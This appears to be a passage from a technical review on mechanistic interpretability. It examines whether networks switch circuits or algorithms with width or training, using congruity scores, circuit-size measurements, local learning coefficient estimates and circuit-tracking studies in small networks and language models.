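*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares internal representations. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so the method generates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit.

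The method then asks whether network A's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of network B, where closeness means how well a linear map can convert one set of representations into the other. It repeats the test with A and B exchanged. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant should be closer only about half the time. Let s be the number of times the variant is closer in n rounds of both tests. The score, called congruity, is

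congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

The congruity is 0 if the variant wins every test (s/n = 2) and 1 if it wins half of them (s/n = 1).

The calibration task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The experimenters wrote six algorithms by hand as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score reflects how different two algorithms are.

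Researchers have used this method to compare GPT-2 and Pythia language models of different widths, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models performed indirect-object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier circuit analyses. Two smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, for reasons that remain unclear.

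The method works without a description of the algorithm, but only if the components outside the circuit are already known, so it is hard to apply when nobody suspects that one circuit has replaced another. The linear maps may also separate two clocks with different frequencies, because a wave at one frequency is not a linear function of waves at another.

### Counting the parts that carry the answer

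In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, Diaoxuan He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how much an experimenter can learn about a mechanism from a limited number of interventions. They build a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain from noisy units so that both have exactly the same output probabilities after a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

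He and colleagues ran their circuit experiments on 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read six bits and reported after each bit whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. To find the units that carry this information, the researchers used interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of a network into another.

Suppose the network has read 110, which contains an even number of ones. The experimenter replaces some of its hidden activations with those from a separate run on 100, which contains an odd number. The network then reads 010. The replaced units carried the information about whether the count was even or odd if the network answers "even", which is right for 100 followed by 010, but not if it answers "odd", which is right for 110 followed by 010.

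He and colleagues calculated the exact success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of bits. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These numbers do not show that the networks use different algorithms, because the same information could be stored in two units or spread over four. The threshold also exaggerates small differences. If the best set of three units succeeds 89.9% of the time, the circuit size is at least four, but at 90.1% it is three or less. In ten networks, the circuit size changed in this way during training while accuracy stayed the same. The success rate of the best set of each size is more informative than a single circuit size.

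Choosing the best of many sets also produces false findings. He and colleagues tested claims about language models that were false by half a percentage point. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts 16% of the time. The certificates they propose limit this error to 5%, but the number of trials needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap to the threshold.

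The method can compare networks of different widths, but wide networks have too many possible sets of units to test them all. Six units form 63 possible sets, while 64 units form about 18 billion billion. In larger models, He and colleagues searched for small sets of attention heads and then tested them on new prompts. To recall capital cities, three models from one family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, needed exactly three, two and three heads respectively, each with at least 99.9% accuracy. But on indirect-object identification, GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random seed also needed two or three heads at a 95% threshold. A difference of one head between two model sizes is therefore weak evidence that size changed the mechanism.

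### A procedure for a width sweep

The change from clock to pizza is a good test case for a width sweep because researchers already know how the two algorithms differ. The experimenter should first train pilot networks to choose the widths, the training length, the rule for scaling the learning rate, and one main measure with its cut-off. These choices should then stay fixed while the experimenter trains networks with new seeds, as in the flat-loss experiment. A general detector such as the refit or the LLC can serve as a second measure in case the networks learn an unexpected algorithm.

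The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between seeds. If two widths differ on the main measure by one standard deviation of that variation, about 16 networks per width give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they differ by half as much, about 63 networks per width are needed. The experimenter should also compare the losses on training and held-out data. If these differ noticeably between widths, the switch is not silent, and the main measure may partly reflect the networks' confidence.

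An ablation can confirm the mechanism inferred from the measure. For example, replacing attention with a constant average should harm the clock far more than the pizza. Researchers should choose components or frequencies on one set of inputs and test them on another, to avoid the selection error measured by He and colleagues.

Inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree are the most informative. For in-context learning, these are sequences with reassigned labels, and for graph connectivity, they are graphs made of two separate chains of points. Two algorithms that are correct on every possible input never disagree, so the experimenter has to damage the networks first. Rounding the weights until every network's accuracy falls to, say, 90% would make networks of different widths comparable. The experimenter can then check whether the errors cluster on nearly opposite pairs of inputs,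 as they should if a network uses the pizza algorithm.

All these results need to be compared with the variation between seeds. When a measure gives one value per network, the experimenter can shuffle the width labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the observed one. Tensor similarity and congruity compare networks in pairs, so the similarity between a narrow and a wide network has to be compared with the similarity between two seeds of the same width. If narrow and wide networks are as similar to each other as two narrow ones or two wide ones, the sweep gives no evidence of a switch.

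The average across networks can move in the same way whether each network changes gradually or a growing share of them uses the other algorithm. Plotting every network separately would show which is happening. The plot should include the networks that the measure cannot classify, which were the majority in the sweep by Zhong and colleagues.

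## Tracking the learning coefficient during training

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at any point in training without knowing which algorithm the network uses, so the LLC could reveal a switch between circuits that nobody has described. They cannot directly measure the volume that defines it in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they randomly perturb the weights and measure how much the loss rises.

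### Estimating the coefficient

Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a random walk through weight space that starts from the checkpoint. Each step changes the weights w by

−(ε/2) × [nβ × (gradient of the loss) + γ × (w − w*)] + random noise of variance ε

where w* is the checkpoint, n the number of training examples and ε the step size. The gradient, which comes from a small batch, pushes the walk towards lower loss. The second term pulls it back towards the checkpoint with strength γ. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. The estimate is

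estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

To see why this works, take a single direction in which the loss rises as ½μx². Once the walk has settled, this direction contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Each steep direction adds almost ½ to the total, no matter how steep it is, and each flat direction adds nothing. If every direction is either steep or flat, the total is half the number of directions that affect the loss, which matches the definition.

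How much a direction between these extremes contributes depends on the settings. For addition mod 53, Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5, so a direction with μ = 1 contributes 0.43 and one with μ = 0.01 contributes only 0.03. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) covers the same task with a different network and uses nβ = 2 with the same γ, so a direction with μ = 1 would contribute only 0.14. Absolute values from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

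The same effect probably explains why Lakkapragada's study of free energy underestimated the LLC of polynomials, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. The LLC should be about half the number of coefficients. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most 0.001, so the loss is probably too shallow in that direction to affect the walk. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on a narrow range, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

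| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | The walk does not spread out in time, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it infinite |
| Length of the walk | The loss is still rising at the end, and the estimate is too low | The calculation takes longer than necessary |
| Pull γ | The walk escapes to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | The pull hides the shape of the loss |
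| nβ | Moderately steep directions count for too little | The walk needs smaller steps and more of them |

Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along the walk and using only the part after the loss levels off. They also calculate how often an exact version of the sampler would accept each step, and choose a step size that keeps this rate between 90% and 95%. A lower rate is a sign of numerical error. In linear networks, where the correct value is known from theory, their estimates were accurate up to 100 million parameters. But the largest networks needed five times as many steps as the smallest, and each step had to be 25 times smaller.

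To reduce this burden, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) adapts the step size to each weight, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* replaces the walk with a direct estimate of local volume, which needs only a few samples.

### Trajectories in modular addition

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC in networks of width 1,024 that learned addition mod 53, averaging the results over 100 seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once and then barely changed. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while held-out accuracy rose sharply. The LLC estimate uses only training data, yet its curve resembled the held-out loss curve. Runs with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decay strengths gave similar curves.

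They also estimated the total curvature of the loss, the sum of μ over all directions. The LLC and the curvature moved together until the network generalised, and both peaked before held-out accuracy rose. Curvature alone would therefore have been enough to detect grokking in this experiment. After both accuracies levelled off, the LLC kept falling to a plateau, while the curvature began to rise.

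The formula for a single direction shows how this can happen. At Cullen and colleagues' settings, ten directions with μ = 1 add 4.3 to the estimate and 10 to the total curvature. If six of them become flat and the other four steepen to μ = 4, their contribution falls to 1.9 for the estimate and rises to 16 for the curvature. Cullen and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which weight decay keeps simplifying the network and sharpening the directions it still uses, without changing its answers.

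Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, had already found that the LLC estimate follows held-out loss during training. They restricted the sampling walk to directions perpendicular to the gradient, which makes it less likely to drift towards lower loss at checkpoints where training is unfinished. For trained networks that generalised, the estimate was about 8p, twice what they expected for a single circular circuit. For networks that memorised random tables, it was about 0.8p² plus a constant, where 0.8p² is the number of training examples. At p = 25, these formulas give 200 for generalising and, if the constant is not negative, at least 500 for memorising. The LLC can therefore distinguish the two kinds of circuit within one architecture, but Lakkapragada's weak free-energy result suggests that it poorly predicts how long the switch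 between them takes.

### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC to look for changes they had not specified in advance. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers, smoothed its LLC curve, and treated each plateau as the boundary between two stages.

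| Training steps | Change they found in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model begins to learn in context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

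The loss curve did not clearly show these boundaries. The first four stages appeared with all five seeds, but with three of the seeds the last stage split further. The LLC fell during the third stage even though a new part of the induction circuit was forming, so a falling LLC does not necessarily mean that a network is abandoning a circuit.

A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit a linear function to examples in its input. Its LLC curve also had five stages, and standard curvature measures missed three of the four boundaries between them. Two of the boundaries were clearly visible in the loss.

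The match between stages and mechanisms is suggestive, but anyone who tracks many measures is likely to find some change in any long stretch of training. The stage boundaries also depend on the smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the threshold for calling a stretch flat. In addition, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not minima. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable curves by using a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, but they regard the theoretical explanation for this as an open problem.

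### Growth with width

The stages above come from networks of fixed size. A higher LLC in a wider network is not enough to show that the network uses a new mechanism, because Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC grew in proportion to width even though networks of every width generalised. They took this growth as evidence that a wide network is not just the narrow one plus redundant units.

This inference assumes that spare units add nothing to the LLC, but they usually do add to it because changing their parameters can affect the output. For example, a unit with ordinary incoming weights whose p outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing to the answers, but changing any of those outgoing weights would disturb the answers and raise the loss. Such a unit can therefore add as much as p/2 to the LLC, or 26.5 when p = 53. By Cullen and colleagues' formula, a unit in full use adds (3p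 − 1)/2, or 79. Adding spare units can thus also make the LLC grow linearly, though less steeply.

The two explanations predict different ratios between the LLCs of wide and narrow networks. Suppose 50 units are enough to solve the task and each spare unit adds the full 26.5. Widening the network from 75 to 300 units would then raise the LLC from about 4,600 to 10,600, or 2.3-fold. If all the units were in full use, it would rise fourfold. An unknown constant factor in the estimates would not affect these ratios, but a bias that changed with width would.

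The training data for this task also limit the true LLC to about 29,800. If the LLC kept growing in proportion to width up to 1,024 units, each unit could add at most 29, which is close to the figure for a spare unit and far below 79. Such growth would therefore count against every unit being in full use.

Panickssery and Vaintrob found much weaker growth. Their largest network had more than three times as many parameters as their smallest, but its learning coefficient estimates were only slightly higher. They used cross-entropy and learned embeddings, whereas Cullen and colleagues used squared error and one-hot inputs, so we can't tell from these studies which difference matters.

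The estimator may add to the growth. Cullen and colleagues kept its settings fixed at every width, whereas Lau and colleagues retuned them for each range of model sizes. Fixed settings add the same amount of noise to every weight, so a wider network receives more noise in total.

The most direct control would be to add spare units to a trained narrow network and estimate its LLC again. If the padded network had as high an LLC as a trained wide one, the growth of the LLC with width would not be evidence about how the wide network works. An experimenter could also prune the wide network to see whether a subset as small as the narrow network produces the same outputs. If it does, the wide network contains a small solution.

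Dividing the LLC by width is the simplest normalisation, but it overcorrects when part of the LLC does not grow with width. A better reference is a network of the same width that has memorised random labels for the same inputs, because the sampler is likely to affect both networks similarly. The experimenter could compare the ratio of the two estimates across widths, after checking that neither estimate changes much with a longer walk or a different nβ.

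The wide network may use the same algorithm as the narrow one, with the same features spread over all its units, even if Cullen and colleagues are right that it does not contain the narrow network.

### Testing the link to circuits at a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared this kind of geometry with a circuit they had identified independently. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training checkpoints, on the task of closing nested brackets. Interventions pointed to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers as the circuit. For each of the 144, the researchers compared the shape of the loss with the effect of removing that component.

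Under standard settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimate may describe models that no longer behave like the one under study. When the pull was strong enough to prevent these changes, the estimate reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues instead used perturbations small enough to preserve the predictions. Within that range the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so they could calculate the estimate from its curvature in each direction.

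Even this cleaner estimate had no single value, because the directions ranged continuously from steep to flat, with no natural cutoff for which to count. When the ratio nβ/γ rose from 10,000 to a million, the count grew about fifteenfold. A comparison between model sizes would have to use the same value of nβ/γ for each model, and ideally several values.

Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in the effect of removing it, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was nearly the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues paired each component's curvature with the median removal effect across all components, so most of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model.

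The count of steep directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own effect and 0.13 with the median effect. But among the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger mainly along directions that were already steep, which raises total curvature but not the count. An LLC curve could therefore stay level while an existing circuit comes to account for more of the output.

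At the final checkpoint, an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) ranked components similarly to the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. They studied only one model size, so their results do not show how the correlation changes with capacity.

### False alarms and misses

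The LLC can change without the network learning a new algorithm. Its continued fall after generalisation in Cullen and colleagues' networks is a likely example. Another is the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, in which many weights of the final normalisation layer shrank to zero late in training. This made the output insensitive to other weights, which probably explains part of a large fall in the LLC. The network also became less accurate on unusually large inputs, so its behaviour changed, though not necessarily its algorithm.

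Training settings can have a similar effect. Lau and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLCs, even when the training loss was close to zero. An experimenter who retunes the learning rate at each width could therefore mistake the effect of the learning rate for an effect of capacity.

A lower LLC does not always mean a simpler algorithm either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

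output = w⁸ × (simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (random lookup table)

The lookup table, at w = 0, has a learning coefficient of 1/16, while the simple function, at w = 1, has a coefficient of 1/2. The lookup table's coefficient is lower because w⁸ is so small near zero that w can vary a lot with almost no effect. In another architecture, the simple function could have the lower coefficient.

A switch between two algorithms with equal coefficients would leave the LLC unchanged. Even very different loss surfaces can have the same LLC. Hoogland and colleagues give the examples x²y⁴ and (x − 1)²(x² + y²)⁴, which both have a coefficient of 1/4 at the origin. In modular addition, multiplying every number by the same constant turns a clock with one frequency into a clock with another and leaves the addition table intact, so the two clocks must have the same LLC on the full table. Panickssery and Vaintrob's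 networks for p = 53 contained between four and seven circular circuits, yet their LLC estimates were all within about 10% of each other.

Measurements of single components can also miss redundancy. In Pythia-1B, removing all eight heads of the first layer together did far more damage than expected from removing each head separately. Changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with their joint effect (0.03).

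Nobody appears to have compared the LLCs of clock and pizza networks. Comparing them at a fixed width, with enough seeds to measure how much the LLC normally varies between runs, would show whether the LLC can detect the best-documented candidate for a silent switch.

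## Observations of language models

The experiments described so far mostly used small networks that learned a single task. A language model learns thousands of skills and facts from the same text, and these compete for its weights much as addition and random answers did in Huang and colleagues' mixed-task experiment. Researchers have observed changes in which components carry out a skill as a language model trains, and have compared a few skills across model sizes. None of the studies below shows that extra capacity alone replaced one algorithm with another.

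### Shifting components during pre-training

Besides estimating the LLC, Ji and colleagues tracked how Pythia-1B learned to close nested brackets during pre-training, the initial training on general text. They measured the contrast, the logit of the correct closing bracket minus the logit of one wrong closing bracket. The table shows how much removing each of three attention heads in layer 7 lowered the contrast on strings with two bracket types. A negative number means removing the head raised the contrast.

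| Training step | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3,000 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 32,000 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 143,000 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

The model relied on head 4 at first, but by the end of training only head 2 still helped. The circuit also shrank. Ji and colleagues removed all the components and restored them one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its contrast. They had to restore 24 components at step 1,000, 16 at step 16,000 and 13 at the end.

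These numbers don't show that the algorithm changed. Ji and colleagues worked out the components' roles in the finished model but not in the early one, so the 24 early components may have carried out the same steps using more components. The early model was also worse at the task, so 80% of its contrast was a different target from 80% of the finished model's.

Another of their results is closer to a silent switch. On strings with four bracket types, the contrast was almost the same at step 32,000 (3.55) as at the end of training (3.54). Removing all eight first-layer heads together lowered it by 2.80 at step 32,000 but by only 1.56 at the end. When the researchers removed the heads one at a time, the effects added up to just 0.08 at step 32,000 and 1.33 at the end. The heads could therefore compensate for one another at first, but later their contributions were largely separate.

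But accuracy fluctuated between these two checkpoints. The researchers removed the heads by setting their outputs to zero, which also removes any constant signal that later layers depend on. In a separate test on the finished model, zeroing the eight heads lowered the contrast by 1.78, while replacing each output with its average for that position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the average signal rather than information about the particular brackets. The change between the two checkpoints may have more to do with this signal than with how the model matches brackets.

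### Circuits that move in later training

Circuits can also change quickly when a finished model trains on new data. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three language models for ten epochs on about 9,200 updated Wikipedia articles. In the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they traced the circuit for naming a country's head of state by keeping the 50,000 connections that contributed most to the answer. The circuit's overlap with its original version dropped sharply after one epoch and kept falling.

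Mousavi and colleagues measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. This measure makes turnover look large. If two circuits of 50,000 connections share 40,000, only a fifth of each circuit is different, but the similarity is 0.67. A connection can also drop out of the top 50,000 while still contributing nearly as much as before. When they tested the original set of connections in later versions of the model, it performed best in the last epochs, so the model had not simply stopped using it.

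In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Hang Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They added up the changes in every connection's effect on the output. Attention components changed more than feed-forward ones.

To test whether circuits change even when a model has nothing left to learn, they fine-tuned one of the models on examples that it already answered correctly. The circuits still changed, but here too performance changed with them. Accuracy on the three tasks fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, perhaps because the model was learning a second task at the same time.

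Chen and colleagues try to distinguish a mechanism that has moved from one that is still changing. They find the circuit twice, using two random samples of the task's examples, and check how well the results agree. If the circuit has moved a long way but the two results agree, they conclude that the model has stored the same information in new components. But agreement only shows that the model works consistently at that moment, which would also be true if it had switched completely to a new algorithm.

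When a circuit moves during fine-tuning, there are practical consequences even if the algorithm stays the same. Some methods fine-tune only the components that matter for a task and freeze the rest. On arithmetic, choosing 800 components from the circuit found before fine-tuning worked no better than choosing 800 at random, but choosing them from the circuit found after a trial run of unrestricted fine-tuning worked better.

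### Different components or a different algorithm

Finding a different set of components is weak evidence of a different algorithm, because the circuit researchers find depends partly on how they look for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that circuits vary with the extraction method, the scoring metric and the wording of the prompt.

Overlap between circuits is also a poor guide to whether they work in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of one task within the same model, testing whether the circuit found on one version can reproduce the model's behaviour on another. It could in fewer than half of the tests. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's version and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. A drop in similarity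 during training could therefore occur whether or not the old circuit still works, so testing the old circuit directly is more informative.

To identify a change of algorithm, researchers need to know which intermediate quantities the model computes. In the bracket task, a model could keep track of every open bracket or match only the most recent opening bracket. Both methods give the right answer after "( [", but after "( [ ]" the first gives ")" and the second gives "]", so a switch between them would show up in the model's answers. If both methods were always correct, researchers would need interchange interventions, like those on the networks that tracked odd and even counts, to tell them apart.

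It can be hard to settle which algorithm even a small network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how later researchers twice revised Chughtai and colleagues' account of how networks combine the elements of a mathematical group. Similarly, when a language model appears to switch algorithms, the first description of what it was doing might just have been incomplete.

### Grammar at three model sizes

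Another problem with comparing models of different sizes is that other things usually change along with capacity. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text. They tested the models' grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

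Researchers divided sentence pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text. Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unfamiliar ones in nearly every run on five kinds of grammar. Random divisions of the same size rarely produced such a delay.

The delay resembles grokking, but it is not direct evidence of a memorising circuit. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier even for a model that has memorised no phrases. The random divisions do not control for this. A phrase also counted as familiar if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even after the model had learned to judge it correctly.

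On most of the tests, the smallest model reached 80% accuracy on unfamiliar phrases before the largest did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a small model has less room and must therefore extract general patterns sooner. But capacity was not the only difference:

| | 35 million parameters | 130 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Training tokens | About 200 million | About 200 million |
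| Tokens per parameter | About 5.7 | About 1.5 |

The largest model may have been slower just because its learning rate was half as high. Only the 60-million-parameter model had three random seeds, so chance could also explain some of the difference. Comparing the models at equal training loss would show whether the largest was behind only on grammar or on everything. In any case, the result concerns how quickly models generalise, not which mechanism they eventually use.

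### Factual recall and in-context learning across model families

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares mechanisms more directly, using three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh zeroed the outputs of attention heads and measured the damage to factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". Zeroing every head in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by 97% in the 1.5-billion model and 93% in the 7-billion model. The most important head was also in a different layer, the fifth in the 0.5-billion model and the first in the 1.5-billion model.

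The evidence for a change of mechanism is weak, although Venkatesh calls this a phase transition. The smallest model has 24 layers with 14 heads each, and the middle one has 28 layers with 12 heads each, so depth and head count changed along with size. The paper also gives two different figures for how many heads he had to remove to disable recall in the smallest model, eight in the text and one in a table. Because the first layer feeds all the others, zeroing it may garble the model's input rather than remove a circuit for recalling facts. The bracket experiment on Pythia-1B shows how much of the damage can come from the zeroing itself.

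The apparent effect of model size also depends on which facts the researcher tests. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove from each Pythia model to eliminate 80% of its accuracy.

| Parameters | Facts that the model itself knows | Facts that all three models know |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 135 | 135 |
| 1.4 billion | 36 | 50 |
| 6.9 billion | 4 | 93 |

When each model is tested on the facts it knows, recall seems to depend on far fewer heads as models grow. But larger models know more facts, including harder ones, so each model is tested on a different set. On the shared facts, the trend reverses between the two larger models, and neither column shows which algorithm the models use.

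The evidence about which mechanism produces in-context learning is weaker for larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers. For large models with feed-forward layers, the evidence is mainly correlational, and other attention heads may also contribute. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, and describes them as separate but correlated mechanisms. If models of different sizes relied on different kinds of head, that could be an example of capacity affecting which circuit a model uses.

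Some pairs of the Pythia models in that work allow a better comparison because they come close to differing only in width. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers and 384 heads, but each head in the larger model has twice as many dimensions. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also share their depth and head count. Learning rates and tokens per parameter still differ within each pair. Comparing the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters would mix up the effects of width and depth, because the smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 16.

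Some results suggest that mechanisms stay the same across model sizes. Venkatesh found a first-layer bottleneck in the two larger Qwen models, and average congruity is high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

### Why the average loss stays smooth

A language model's loss is an average over all the tokens it predicts, so a large change in one skill may barely affect it. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 2.0 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by

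(2.0 − 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.00015

In the grammar experiment, the training loss fell from 4.91 at step 600 to 4.00 at step 2,000, or about 0.00065 per step. Learning the whole skill would lower the average loss by about a quarter of that per-step drop. A thousand such skills learned at different times during those 1,400 steps would together lower the loss by 0.15, and the loss curve could still look smooth.

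Measurements by Muckatira and colleagues show a similar mismatch. Between steps 400 and 500, accuracy on one test of determiner-noun agreement rose from 44% to 70%. The training loss fell by only 0.15 over the same period, its smallest drop between neighbouring checkpoints in the first 600 steps.

Average loss can improve while a skill gets worse. In a longer run, Mousavi and colleagues trained their smallest model for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The loss fell quickly and levelled off, while factual recall peaked at about 38% within the first five epochs and then fell to between 20% and 23%.

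The quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues is one formal version of the averaging argument. It assumes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If these frequencies follow a power law, the average loss does too, even though the network learns each skill abruptly. By the same reasoning, loss could vary smoothly with width even if different skills changed mechanism at different widths.

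Measuring each skill separately would reveal changes that averaging hides, but it could still miss a switch between two circuits that perform almost equally well. If a model replaced one correct circuit with another and the loss on the relevant tokens fell from 0.50 to 0.49, the average loss would change by a millionth. The loss on that skill alone would change by only 0.01, which could easily be smaller than the variation between seeds.

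### What a decisive study would look like

A decisive study would need a skill for which researchers already know two successful algorithms and an intervention that distinguishes them. Researchers could mix a synthetic task, such as modular addition or the Markov-chain task, into ordinary training text and look for the known circuits in a model that also has to learn language. They would have to check that the circuits still take a recognisable form in that model.

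Researchers could then follow the earlier procedure for a width sweep, keeping the depth, number of heads and order of training data the same. The ratio of training tokens to parameters is harder to control because wider models have more parameters. If every model is trained on the same text, the ratio falls as width grows, and keeping it constant means training wider models on more text. The study should therefore include both series. If the mechanism changed at about the same width in each, the amount of training would be unlikely to explain the change.

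At each width, researchers should measure the loss on the chosen skill separately from the average loss. They should test the mechanism with interchange interventions or by replacing outputs with their averages, because zeroing them can cause unrelated damage. The evidence would be strong if these interventions had clearly different effects in narrow and wide models whose losses on the skill were practically equal.

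Training the models near the crossover for much longer would show whether width affected only how quickly they reached a circuit. Finding circuits in the largest models can take an impractical amount of computation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, so a first study would probably have to be limited to models of up to about a billion parameters.
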